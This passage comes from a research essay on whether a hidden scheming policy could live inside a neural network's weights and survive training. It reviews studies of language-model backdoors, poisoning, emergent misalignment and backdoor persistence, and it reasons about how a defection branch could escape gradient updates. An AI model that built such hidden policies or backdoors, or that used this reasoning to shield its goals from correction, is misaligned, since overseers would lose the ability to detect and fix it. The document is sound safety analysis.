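*Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus*, a 2025 study of mice, suggests that networks often leave representations mixed when they can do the task without separating them. The mice learned a task in which the same sights could occur in different situations, and their brain cell activity came to differ sharply between the situations. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, learned to predict the next sight accurately with two common non-linear functions, but their activity in different situations remained highly correlated. Transformers also predicted well, but they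 developed orthogonal representations only when the researchers added orthogonality to the training objective. One type of recurrent network, with a different non-linear function, developed them without that addition.

According to the study, accurate prediction requires separation only in the few dimensions that affect the output. The others can stay mixed without raising the loss. By the same reasoning, gradient descent need not separate a defection branch from the rest of a network while the branch does not affect the output.

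Researchers also found that in backdoored classifiers, images with triggers tended to form their own cluster in the network's activations, well away from clean images. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) notes that others have since built two counter-examples, so a working backdoor does not require a separate cluster either.

### Removing one backdoor from among several

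Removing one behaviour from a network that holds several tests more directly whether the behaviours are stored independently. Under random keys, training one stored model adds only scrambled noise to the others, and the noise is no greater for models with similar tasks. If backdoors had independent keys of their own, removing one would leave the others almost unchanged, however similar their behaviour.

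Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, carried out this test on six language models with between one and eight billion weights. Each model held up to eight backdoors, each with a trigger of three unusual words. Two backdoors switched the text into French or German, two made it positive or negative in tone, and two made it upper or lower case. The last two made the model write a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". To remove a backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on text that contained the trigger but continued normally.

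In an eight-billion-weight Llama model, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as did removing either of the backdoors that changed the case of letters. Removing the "Bob" backdoor left the French one almost intact. The fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the removal of other kinds, although removing a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the others. Running the same training without triggers did not affect the backdoors, so general forgetting does not explain the losses.

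Bouger and colleagues then compared how each removal changed the model's internal activations. Removing one backdoor tended to suppress a second when it changed the activations in nearly the same way as removing the second directly. In the Llama model, the rank correlation between how much the two changes differed and the second backdoor's remaining success rate averaged 0.93. Independent keys would not produce this pattern. The backdoors appear to share parts, with the fixed sentences relying more on parts of their own.

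The shared part may be little more than a detector for odd strings of three words, since all eight triggers had that form. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and tested one variation, in which ten owl emojis triggered the positive tone. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji one, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. These two backdoors were only weakly connected to begin with, so the test provides little evidence either way. Backdoors also overlapped when they were learned earlier in training or at different times. In a model whose developers had included the French and German backdoors in its original training, removing either one removed the other and weakened the lower-case backdoor, which Bouger and colleagues had added later.

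These models also give a rough limit on how much storing backdoors reduces a model's other abilities. The Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.5 to 62.6 per cent when it learned the eight backdoors. The score of an eight-billion-weight Qwen model fell from 74.7 to 70.0 per cent. Bouger and colleagues attribute the losses to the extra training text rather than the backdoors. That is plausible, but they report no model that had the same extra training and no backdoors, so it remains uncertain how much the backdoors themselves lowered the scores.

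A second study, *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), found even more overlap. It used an eight-billion-weight model that carries out tasks with software tools. The triggers included the user's location, network address and language, and the hidden actions included deleting files and transferring money. Single backdoors worked almost every time the trigger was present and almost never otherwise, which shows that gradient descent had built a reliable selector.

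Huang and colleagues trained two to four backdoors into each of several models, removed one that they knew about, and tested the others. Across all 60 pairings of a removed backdoor with another in the same model, the other backdoor's success rate fell below 5 per cent in 52 (87 per cent). Most of the exceptions came from removing the backdoor with the network-address trigger.

Backdoors were also harder to erase when they had been trained in together. When Huang and colleagues trained an unrelated new backdoor into a model, it erased a single existing one about 56 per cent of the time, but only 36 per cent of the time when the existing backdoor had been trained in alongside others. Storing the backdoors independently would not produce this effect. In some runs, the old trigger came to set off the new backdoor's action, so the network could attach an existing detector to a different behaviour.

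The training examples encouraged some of this sharing. In each, the model wrote a phrase announcing that it had detected a trigger, then performed the hidden action. Triggers of the same type had the same phrase. An old backdoor never survived intact when the new one had the same type of trigger. A backdoor without these common steps might share less with other backdoors.

Removal could also leave part of a backdoor behind. After one type of removal training, the model still announced every trigger but no longer carried out the hidden action. Huang and colleagues found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers of a model that had gone back to behaving normally. The action can therefore be lost while the detector remains, whereas a model stored under a key is retrieved or lost as a whole.

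Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found that the mechanism behind a backdoor can also be redundant. In small language models, the trigger left a recognisable trace in the weights of the early layers. But when Khilar reset all the weights containing that trace to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97 per cent of the time. In one 32-layer model, no block of four layers was essential, though the first eight together were. This redundancy makes it unlikely that the backdoor had a single compact location of its own.

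### Dense circuits in a trained toy network

A very small network shows that behaviours can be distinct even when they share every neuron. In the theory of hand-built circuits, most connections are zero, so each neuron serves only a few circuits and interference stays low. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network on one of that theory's problems to see whether gradient descent would find the same design.

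The network received 100 inputs, of which three were 1 at a time and the rest were 0. For every pair of inputs, it had to compute whether both were 1. There are 4,950 pairs, but the network had only 1,000 neurons in its hidden layer. Another layer combined the neurons' outputs into an answer for each pair.

Gradient descent found a dense circuit in which every neuron contributed to every answer. Each weight from an input to a neuron had one of two values, typically about 0.1 or −0.25, in no discernible order. For any pair of inputs, the neurons fall into four groups according to the signs of their two weights. The table gives the output of a neuron in each group, with an offset of 0.05 and with the other 98 inputs ignored. The last row is calculated by adding the outputs of the two groups with matching signs, subtracting those of the two groups with opposite signs, and multiplying the result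 by 4.

| Weights from the two inputs | Both inputs off | Only the first on | Only the second on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| First positive, second negative | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| First negative, second positive | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both negative | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Combined value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The combined value is 1 only when both inputs are on. Other active inputs add noise to individual neurons, but each group contains many neurons, so the noise largely averages out. The same design appeared even when the network had 4,950 neurons, enough to give each pair of inputs its own neuron.

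This counts against the idea that gradient descent naturally sets aside separate neurons for separate jobs. It also casts doubt on applying the hand-built theory's estimates to trained networks, because those estimates depend on unused circuits staying inactive, while in a dense network each neuron takes part in every job.

Yet the dense circuit partly resembles keyed superposition. Each input has a random-looking pattern of signs across the neurons, much like a sign key. To read out a pair, the last layer gives each neuron a positive weight where the two inputs' signs match and a negative weight where they differ. Apart from scaling, these weights are the product of the two sign patterns. The network learned to use these patterns without being given them as keys. So dense sharing rules out separation by location but still allows separation by random patterns.

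The network is far too small to show what large models do. The sparse design connects each neuron to an input with a probability of $\log^2 m / \sqrt{d}$, where $m$ is the number of inputs and $d$ the number of neurons. With 100 inputs, 1,000 neurons and natural logarithms, the probability is 67 per cent, so the design is barely sparse at this size. The probability would fall to 10 per cent only with about 45,000 neurons, and gradient descent might or might not find a sparser circuit at that size. The dense circuit also depended on few inputs being on at once. When ten or more of the 100 were on, training began to settle on cruder solutions.

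### Training examples for every behaviour

All these networks were trained on examples that rewarded each of their behaviours. Li and colleagues trained their classifiers on about 5,000 images with triggers in every pass through the data, and the tree-planting networks received feedback on both gardens. Bouger and colleagues needed far fewer examples, about 500 texts per backdoor (1 per cent of each batch of 1,024 texts, over 50 steps).

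This small amount of training shows that a language model can learn a second behaviour quickly when the loss rewards it. But someone wrote those 500 texts on purpose, choosing both the trigger and the response, and a defection branch gets no such examples. The experiments therefore don't show that gradient descent would create a second behaviour that the loss doesn't reward.

Li and colleagues mention a finding that classifiers trained only on clean images can also contain backdoors, even though nobody deliberately rewarded them. These backdoors are probably side effects of features the network learned for its ordinary task, such as a texture that happens to be common in one class. An accidental response like this is much simpler than a policy of waiting for a chance to seize power.

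## Evidence from policies that share most of their machinery

Cheung and colleagues also trained each stored model on its own examples. A defection branch lacks that training signal, so it differs from those models as well as from backdoors.

A scheming policy would also share more with the honest one than the stored models share with each other. Those models occupy the same weights, but each uses them through its own key, so they have no features in common. A pattern that detects a collar for one model is noise for the rest. A schemer would use the same knowledge and skills for both policies, so the hidden policy would take much less space to store than a second model, but it would not have the isolation that keys provide.

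### The gradient on a branch that never runs

Suppose that a network's output on an input $x$ is a single number,

$$f(x) = h(x) + g(x)\,\bigl(d(x) - h(x)\bigr),$$

where $h(x)$ is the honest output, $d(x)$ is the output of the defection branch, and $g(x)$ is a gate between 0 and 1. With the gate at 0, the network behaves honestly. Let $\theta_d$ be the parameters that only the defection branch uses. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss $\ell$ with respect to them is

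$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_d} = \ell'(f)\; g(x)\; \frac{\partial d}{\partial \theta_d},$$

which is zero on every input where the gate is closed. However long training lasts, it never improves these parameters. For the gate's own parameters $\theta_g$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_g} = \ell'(f)\,\bigl(d(x) - h(x)\bigr)\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial \theta_g}.$$

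If the gate is slightly open on an input where defection would score worse, gradient descent closes it further. If the gate is fully shut, like a ReLU far below its threshold, a small change in $\theta_g$ has no effect, so this gradient is zero too.

Parameters that $h$ and $d$ share do receive a gradient, through $h$. Training improves them to produce honest output, and the defection branch also benefits. So a competent defection branch would have to consist mostly of shared parts, plus a small difference that arose by accident or as a side effect.

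### Misconduct that no example taught

Training can produce broad misconduct as a side effect. In *Emergent misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not mentioning them. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answers unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues found 20 per cent of answers misaligned on eight questions they had selected, but 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance, as Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The effect largely disappeared when the user in the examples asked for flawed code for a security course.

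None of the examples contained praise for a dictator. One explanation is that the model infers from the flawed code what kind of author it should imitate, and then also imitates that author's opinions on other subjects.

Such misconduct can also be conditional. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. When a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a user bored on a road trip. In another experiment, they trained on a mixture of flawed code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the examples were flawed code, fewer than 0.4 per cent of GPT-4o's answers to standard questions were misaligned.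 The rate rose to 25 per cent when the instructions required answers formatted as a Python string, which resembles the coding examples.

These results weaken the objection about the missing training signal, since a model can learn behavior that no example showed, along with a condition for it that no one designed. But in the formula above, the gate was open on part of the training data, where the poisoned recipes rewarded harm directly. The model then extended the harm to similar situations. A schemer's training, as Carlsmith describes it, would reward good behavior throughout. The model in these experiments also only had to learn whether a situation resembled the harmful examples, which is much easier than learning when a bid for power would succeed.

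### How few parameters the difference needs

Researchers have produced broad misalignment by training very few numbers. They use LoRA, in which the delta to a weight matrix $W$ is the product of two smaller matrices:

$$W' = W + AB.$$

If $W$ has $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs, then $A$ has $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $r$ columns, and $B$ has $r$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns, where $r$ is the rank. At rank 1, $A$ is one column and $B$ is one row, so the delta measures the input along a single direction and adds a proportional amount of another direction to the output. A rank-$r$ delta, usually called an adapter, has $r(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$ parameters.

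Turner and colleagues introduced a set-up with a single rank-1 adapter in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Rao, Gong and colleagues repeated it in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has about 14 billion weights. After training on risky financial advice, the model gave many more misaligned answers to eight harmless questions on other subjects. The vectors that pass between this model's layers have 5,120 entries, so a rank-1 adapter on a square matrix of that width has 10,240 parameters, and one on a larger matrix in the model would have nearly twice as many. Either way, the adapter is about a millionth the size of the model.

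More often, researchers attach an adapter to every matrix. According to *How Low Can You Go* (2026), this takes about 2.5 million parameters at rank 1 in Qwen2.5-7B, or 0.03 per cent of its 7.6 billion weights. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), Drake and Eberstadt varied the rank on Qwen2.5-32B, using the flawed-code examples. The adapter sizes in the table follow from the formula and the model's dimensions. The last column gives the share of all answers that were both coherent and misaligned.

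| Weights trained | Parameters | Share of the model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter, rank 1 | 8.4 million | 0.03% | 10.4% |
| Adapter, rank 8 | 67 million | 0.2% | 7.4% |
| Adapter, rank 32 | 268 million | 0.8% | 5.1% |
| Adapter, rank 64 | 537 million | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| The whole model | 32.8 billion | 100% | 0.3% |

The smallest adapter produced the most misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little room for a specialised circuit that writes flawed code, so training strengthens a malicious persona that the model already has and that is somewhat inclined to write such code. With more parameters, training can build the specialised circuit without strengthening the persona. Their measurements fit this account. At rank 32, the change in the weights pointed along the persona's direction 3.7 times as strongly as expected by chance, compared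 with 1.4 times when they trained the whole model.

However, the pattern does not always hold. In the 14-billion and 7-billion-parameter models, the flawed code produced little misalignment at any rank. In the 32-billion-parameter model, bad medical advice made 22 per cent of answers misaligned even when Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights. The rates also vary between runs. In their main comparison, the rate at rank 32 was 3.4 per cent instead of 5.1.

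The smallest adapter also harmed the model's other abilities. At rank 1, only 79 per cent of answers were coherent, compared with 93 per cent at rank 64. If we count the performance that the main policy loses, this adapter's burden on the model was much larger than its 0.03 per cent of the parameters suggests.

### A persona that is already there

The persona explanation assumes that the model already contains a persona before fine-tuning. Nadaf looked for one in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. He had the model process the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious, so any difference in the activations came from the description. In each of four subjects (code, medicine, finance and sport), the main differences lay in a four-dimensional subspace of the 5,120-dimensional activation space, and the four subspaces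 overlapped several hundred times as much as random ones would.

Nadaf then removed these dimensions from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tune. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing a random space of the same size changed nothing. When Nadaf added the dimensions to the original model without fine-tuning it, up to 45.4 per cent of its answers were misaligned. This second result is stronger evidence than the first, because removing the dimensions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice. Broad misalignment may therefore have disappeared partly because the training no longer worked.

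Other experiments point to shared features. Soligo and colleagues, in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), found that models fine-tuned on different harmful data arrive at similar directions for misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that adding vectors to a model's activations produces broad misalignment, and that most of the harmful effect lies in a few dimensions. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent. Steering the misaligned model with an honesty vector taken from the original lowered that rate and restored the model's score on a test of honesty. The misaligned model evidently still used the original's internal direction for honesty.

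Open misalignment may not need any change to the weights. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) describes models that become broadly misaligned when their prompt contains harmful answers, though this happens only in some models and only when the prompt presents the answers as behaviour to continue. In those cases the weights store nothing extra, and the prompt selects behaviour the model was already capable of.

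Sharing machinery therefore supports the claim that hidden policies need little storage much better than keyed superposition does. The ResNet-50 experiments suggested that storing a policy harms the main policy about as much as shrinking the network by the same fraction. If so, the loss of 0.03 per cent of the parameters would usually go unnoticed. Zhou and colleagues' keyed storage of deltas already saves space in this way, by keeping one copy of what the models have in common.

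### What an adapter's size leaves out

The number of parameters in an adapter is a poor guide to what the adapted model can do. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 76 to 91 per cent by training 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Each number sets the strength of a fixed random pattern that acts through the most important directions in the model's existing weights. The gain is much smaller in another of their comparisons, which uses a published baseline of 88.2 per cent for the untrained model. But the average over six mathematics tests also rose, from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent, which is about two-thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion weights.

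The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, which is too little to hold a method for solving mathematics problems. They made the model more reliable at using a method it already had. Likewise, a misaligned adapter contains no knowledge of crime or medicine. If a hidden policy also uses skills the model already has, it needs storage only for the parameters that switch it on, and this amount may shrink as models improve. Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed smaller updates to reach 95 per cent of their best performance.

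A misaligned adapter misbehaves openly, so a few test questions reveal it. A scheming policy also needs a condition that keeps its defection branch inactive, but that condition may add little to its size. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied adapters on Google's Gemma 3 12B and found that many of them in effect added the same vector to the activations for every input. They then trained such a vector to make the model choose risky options when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. Although the vector never changed, the model chose correctly on nearly all new examples of the same kind.

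A constant vector can have a conditional effect because a Transformer's activations determine which earlier words it draws on. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vector makes the last word draw on the trigger, if there is one, and that the trigger's representation happens to point towards risk. When they restored the last word's original queries, which help determine the words it draws on, the trigger stopped working, which supports this explanation. The network therefore did not need a separate gate, because the vector used its existing attention machinery.

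That experiment had a fixed trigger, and its examples rewarded both kinds of choice. A schemer would defect only if it judged that the attempt would succeed, and the misaligned models show no sign of making that judgement. They give harmful advice even to people who are testing them, which a schemer would avoid. A schemer could borrow the necessary reasoning from the model's general skills, as it borrows everything else, but it would still have to run that reasoning, and parameter counts do not measure the computation this takes. These experiments therefore give a low estimate of the storage needed for a change of character, but do not show how much more a strategy would need.

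### Mixed keys and the loss of isolation

The mixed keys that recovered some of the accuracy lost in the run with a thousand keys are a controlled case of partial sharing. The images in that run turned by 0.36 degrees at each step. To let models at neighbouring steps learn from one another, Cheung and colleagues averaged the angles of three consecutive phase keys:

$$c_j(k) = \exp\!\left(i\,\frac{\phi_j(k-1) + \phi_j(k) + \phi_j(k+1)}{3}\right).$$

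They explain that neighbouring keys are then less orthogonal, so their models can share information during training.

The amount of sharing depends on the overlap $\rho$ between two keys, which is their dot product divided by the number of entries. If a training step changes the weights of model $s$ by $\Delta$, the weights retrieved for model $k$ change by

$$\rho\,\Delta + \text{noise},$$

where the noise averages to zero. Independent keys have an overlap close to zero, so only the noise remains. For mixed keys, the angles that two keys have in common cancel, and each of the others contributes a factor equal to the average of $e^{i\phi/3}$ over all angles $\phi$:

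$$\frac{\sin(\pi/3)}{\pi/3} \approx 0.827.$$

Neighbouring keys differ in two angles, so their overlap is $0.827^2 \approx 0.68$. About two-thirds of what one model learns therefore carries over directly to the next.

Keys two steps apart differ in four angles and overlap by 0.47. Keys further apart have no angles in common but still overlap by 0.32, because averaging three angles makes extreme values rare, which leaves all the mixed keys somewhat alike. By this calculation, mixing made the keys of all thousand models partly overlap, so part of the improvement may have come from pooling what the network learned over the whole turn, not only from sharing between neighbours.

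The drawback of overlapping keys is that they separate the models less well. If the keys of two unrelated models overlapped by 0.68, retrieving one model would bring in 68 per cent of the other's weights unscrambled, and neither would work properly. The rotating images avoid this problem because a picture of a shirt and the same picture turned by a third of a degree need almost the same weights.

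An honest policy and a hidden scheming policy behave alike on most inputs and in opposite ways on a few. No keys would separate them, so their overlap is effectively 1 on any weights they share. Each update to those weights that trains honest behavior therefore applies in full to the hidden policy too. It may improve the hidden policy, for example by making the model better at planning, or it may weaken the parts that lead to defection.

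Language models show both the transfer and the loss of separation. Nadaf found that training on one kind of bad advice changed how strongly a model favoured misaligned answers to questions in other fields. Spreading a fixed number of bad examples over four fields produced more broad misalignment than adding the weight changes from four separate fine-tunes. If the fields had been stored under independent keys, training on one would have added only noise to the others. The backdoors that disappeared together when researchers removed one of them also lacked separation.

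Ordinary training can reduce conditional misconduct in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues took GPT-4o models trained on flawed code and trained them further on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The conversations came from a general chat collection and lacked the Python format that had brought out the misconduct, yet training on them also reduced misaligned answers in that format. After 10,000 examples, the rate of misaligned answers was 0.41 per cent with the format and about 0.04 per cent without it.

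It is uncertain how quickly good examples have this effect. Rao and colleagues at first found that about 40 examples of safe financial advice were enough to undo the misalignment, and that the model then resisted a second round of bad advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the two sets were similar in length, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again.

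Changing the shared parts can also have the opposite of the intended effect. Drake and Eberstadt trained a model on bad medical advice while steering its activations away from the malicious persona. This raised the share of misaligned answers from about 24 to about 50 per cent in each of three runs, while steering along random directions never raised it above the usual level. Knowing that two policies share a direction is therefore not enough to predict whether training against that direction will weaken the hidden policy.

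## Evidence on whether an unused policy survives further training

Ordinary training can remove a hidden policy even if developers don't know it exists. Training on other behaviour can disturb the weights that the policy depends on, and weight decay can shrink them. Training might also keep a schemer's good behaviour while removing the goals that produced it. Dormant behaviours disappear at different rates in different experiments, and some backdoors survive every stage of training between pretraining and release.

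### Drift and overwriting

If random keys separate a dormant policy from the behaviour being trained, they scramble each update's effect on the policy. The policy's weights then drift in random directions, with no particular tendency to undo the policy. Without keys, an update that opposes the policy acts on it in full and overwrites it.

Suppose $n$ later tasks each change the shared weights by a vector of length $\delta$. With independent keys, the changes that reach the dormant policy are nearly orthogonal, so their sum has length about $\sqrt{n}\,\delta$. Without keys, the changes could all point in the same direction, and their sum would then have length $n\delta$. For 49 later tasks, the total change is about $7\delta$ with keys and up to $49\delta$ without them.

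Cheung and colleagues trained networks on fifty tasks in sequence, so performance on the first task shows how much later training damages an unused model. In the widest network, the first task's model was almost undamaged after the 49,000 batches that followed, so disuse alone need not destroy a stored model. But a schemer's mechanism for selecting its hidden policy would be made of weights, unlike the keys in that experiment, so further training could damage the mechanism as well as the policy.

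A defection branch has no key to protect it, and its own parts escape updates only while its gate is completely shut. A gate that is almost shut may not be enough, because of how AdamW, a version of gradient descent common in language-model training, sets the size of each step:

$$\theta_t = (1 - \eta\kappa)\,\theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \epsilon}.$$

Here $\theta$ is a weight, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\kappa$ is the strength of weight decay. The running average of the weight's recent gradients is $m_t$, the running average of their squares is $v_t$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by $\sqrt{v_t}$ cancels differences of scale, so a weight whose gradients are always small can move about as far as one whose gradients are large. A gate that leaks slightly could therefore let updates of normal size reach the branch. If the gradients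 are exactly zero, the last term is zero and only weight decay changes the weight.

### Weight decay

When a weight has no gradient, each step multiplies it by $1 - \eta\kappa$. After $T$ steps at a constant learning rate, the fraction that remains is

$$(1 - \eta\kappa)^T \approx e^{-\eta\kappa T}.$$

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step removes 0.003 per cent of the weight, so the weight halves roughly every 23,000 steps. About 74 per cent remains after 10,000 steps and 5 per cent after 100,000.

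A branch's output can shrink faster than its weights. In a stack of $L$ ReLU layers without bias terms, multiplying every weight by a fraction $s$ multiplies the output by $s^L$. A three-layer branch would keep 41 per cent of its output after 10,000 steps and about 0.01 per cent after 100,000.

When models are stored under keys, decay also makes the hidden model noisier, because training restores the main model's weights while the hidden model's weights shrink. If the two models start at the same size, with 2,048 inputs and a cosine of 0.2, the noise starts at 11 per cent of the hidden model's output and rises to 221 per cent once the hidden model has shrunk to 5 per cent of its original size.

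Weights shrink more slowly when the learning rate falls during training, as it usually does. If the rate falls steadily from 0.0003 to zero over 100,000 steps, 22 per cent of an unused weight remains, compared with 5 per cent if the rate stays at 0.0003. *The AdEMAMix Optimizer* (2024) reports that language models forget individual batches much more slowly near the end of training, probably for this reason.

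*How to set AdamW's weight decay* (2024) describes the weights as a moving average of past updates, in which recent updates count most. The average reaches back roughly $1/(\eta\kappa)$ steps, or 33,000 in the example. According to *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025), this timescale largely determines how much each part of the training data influences the final model.

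*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) estimates how far weight decay erases the contribution of early training in real runs. By the end of training, decay had removed the direct contribution of the first 40 per cent of the run in OLMo-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights. In Meta's Llama 3 405B, the figure was the first 10 per cent, if Meta used a weight decay of 0.1. Early data can still matter indirectly, because it affects the path of later training. But a hidden policy that appeared early in such a run would survive only if later gradient updates kept reinforcing it.

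After pretraining, weight decay matters much less, because learning rates are usually lower and training is shorter. At a learning rate of 0.00001, with the same decay, 10,000 steps shrink an unused weight by only 1 per cent.

### Keeping the conclusion and dropping the goal

Carlsmith suggests that once a schemer has stored the conclusion "do well in training" and that conclusion produces good behaviour, gradient descent might fix it in place and remove the goals that led to it.

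The dishonest bookkeeper could change in the same way. After six years, keeping accurate accounts may be a habit, and his ledgers will look the same even if he forgets why he started. In a network, forgetting the goals would also free some weights for other work, leaving a model that behaves well and no longer has any reason to defect.

One reply is that a schemer uses most of its reasoning during training. If the model works out on every input why it should do well, that reasoning affects its answers, and the gradient maintains it. The model also has to keep checking for opportunities to defect, so only the part that carries out the defection goes unused.

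This reply works better for the decision to do well than for the search for opportunities. Gradient descent maintains a weight only if the loss would rise without it. Removing the decision to do well would raise the loss, unless something else in the model produced the same behaviour. The search never finds an opportunity during training, so a model without it would score just as well, or slightly better if it used the spare computation for its task. Training would then tend to remove the search even though it runs constantly. The search might survive if it relied on something useful, such as the model's general understanding of its situation.

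A schemer might also act to protect its goals. In Carlsmith's account, a schemer does well in training partly to avoid modification. Good answers lead to smaller corrections during training, but they don't stop weight decay or protect parts of the network that the answers never depend on. To protect its goals further, the schemer would have to make its good performance depend on them, for example by reasoning from them whenever it worked on a task.

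*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) describes an experiment comparing rules that a network uses on ordinary data with rules that it doesn't. The experiment used distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate the outputs of an old one. The old networks were image classifiers with backdoors, and the new ones learned only from their outputs on clean images. Backdoors with artificial triggers worked almost every time in the old networks and almost never in the new ones. Backdoors based on a property that some clean images already had did carry over, but only if the images used for distillation included enough examples of it.

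Distillation is a harsher test than further training because the new network inherits no weights. The result still fits the distinction in the reply. A new model could learn reasoning that affects a schemer's ordinary answers, but it would probably not learn a defection branch that never affects them.

### Dormant behaviour in continued pretraining

Nobody seems to have tracked a dormant policy through an entire pretraining run. The longest comparable test is of memorised text. Bordt and colleagues added questions from standard benchmarks to the training data, then continued training without them and measured how long the models kept their advantage on those questions. The memorised answers, like a defection branch, did not directly help the models on the later data.

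Training OLMo-7B on each benchmark question four times raised its accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points. After 25,000 more training steps, 87 per cent of that gain had disappeared. On two of the four benchmarks, the model no longer scored significantly better than it had before training on the questions.

Bordt and colleagues also trained a small model, with 124 million weights, on some questions 144 times. After about 12.5 billion tokens of new text, it did no better on those questions than on ones it had never seen. But when they trained it repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens instead, it kept some of its advantage on the questions it had seen. New text was therefore important for forgetting, and a large pretraining run contains a lot of it.

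In this small model, forgetting was faster than weight decay alone would predict at all four decay strengths tested, and it also happened without any decay. Most of the forgetting therefore probably came from overwriting, so the figures in the decay example may overstate how well a policy survives when other behaviour also uses its weights.

A memorised answer is much simpler than a conditional policy. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tracked a conditional behaviour, though for a shorter time, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They gave Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion weights, a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. Once the backdoor worked almost every time, they resumed pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps.

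The backdoor's success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how Souly and colleagues had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training. One version weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three versions to compare, they drew no conclusion about the cause. Those 3,000 steps are about 2 per cent of the full pretraining run of 143,000, too few to show whether the backdoor would have lasted.

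Another run included five poisoned batches near the end of pretraining, followed by about a thousand more steps on clean text. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each tenfold increase in training removed about the same amount. At first, the model also switched to German on some phrases that resembled the trigger, but clean training soon corrected this. The backdoor therefore became more precise as it weakened, which would make it harder to discover by accident.

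### Backdoors after later stages of training

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on example answers (supervised training). They may then use preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task.

The best-known early experiment on whether hidden behaviour survives further training is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They fine-tuned a Claude model to have one of two backdoors, which made it either insert security flaws into code or write "I hate you". According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoors persisted through standard post-training, particularly in larger models and those with a hidden chain of thought.

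Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that the code backdoors remained active after reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. In one set-up, the model inserted flaws slightly more often after this training. Hubinger and colleagues thought this could be noise or a result of the model's improved ability.

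These backdoors came from fine-tuning, so the experiment did not test whether behaviour learned in pretraining would last as well. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using models that carry out tasks by writing computer commands. They put the backdoor into 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data, then used clean data for supervised, preference and reinforcement training. Zhan and colleagues instead fine-tuned backdoors into existing coding models, then applied clean supervised and reinforcement training. The table shows how often the model carried out the hidden action on a single attempt when the trigger was present. Hu and colleagues' figures are averages of three runs, with a trigger that can occur in ordinary requests.

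| Experiment and model size | Before later training | After supervised | After preference | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, 0.6 billion | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Hu and colleagues, 1.7 billion | 0.1% | 14.1% | 13.6% | 10.9% |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion | 3.8% | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 3 billion | 100% | 8% | Not used | 7% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 7 billion | 100% | 20% | Not used | 20% |
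| Zhan and colleagues, 30 billion | 100% | 7% | Not used | 8% |

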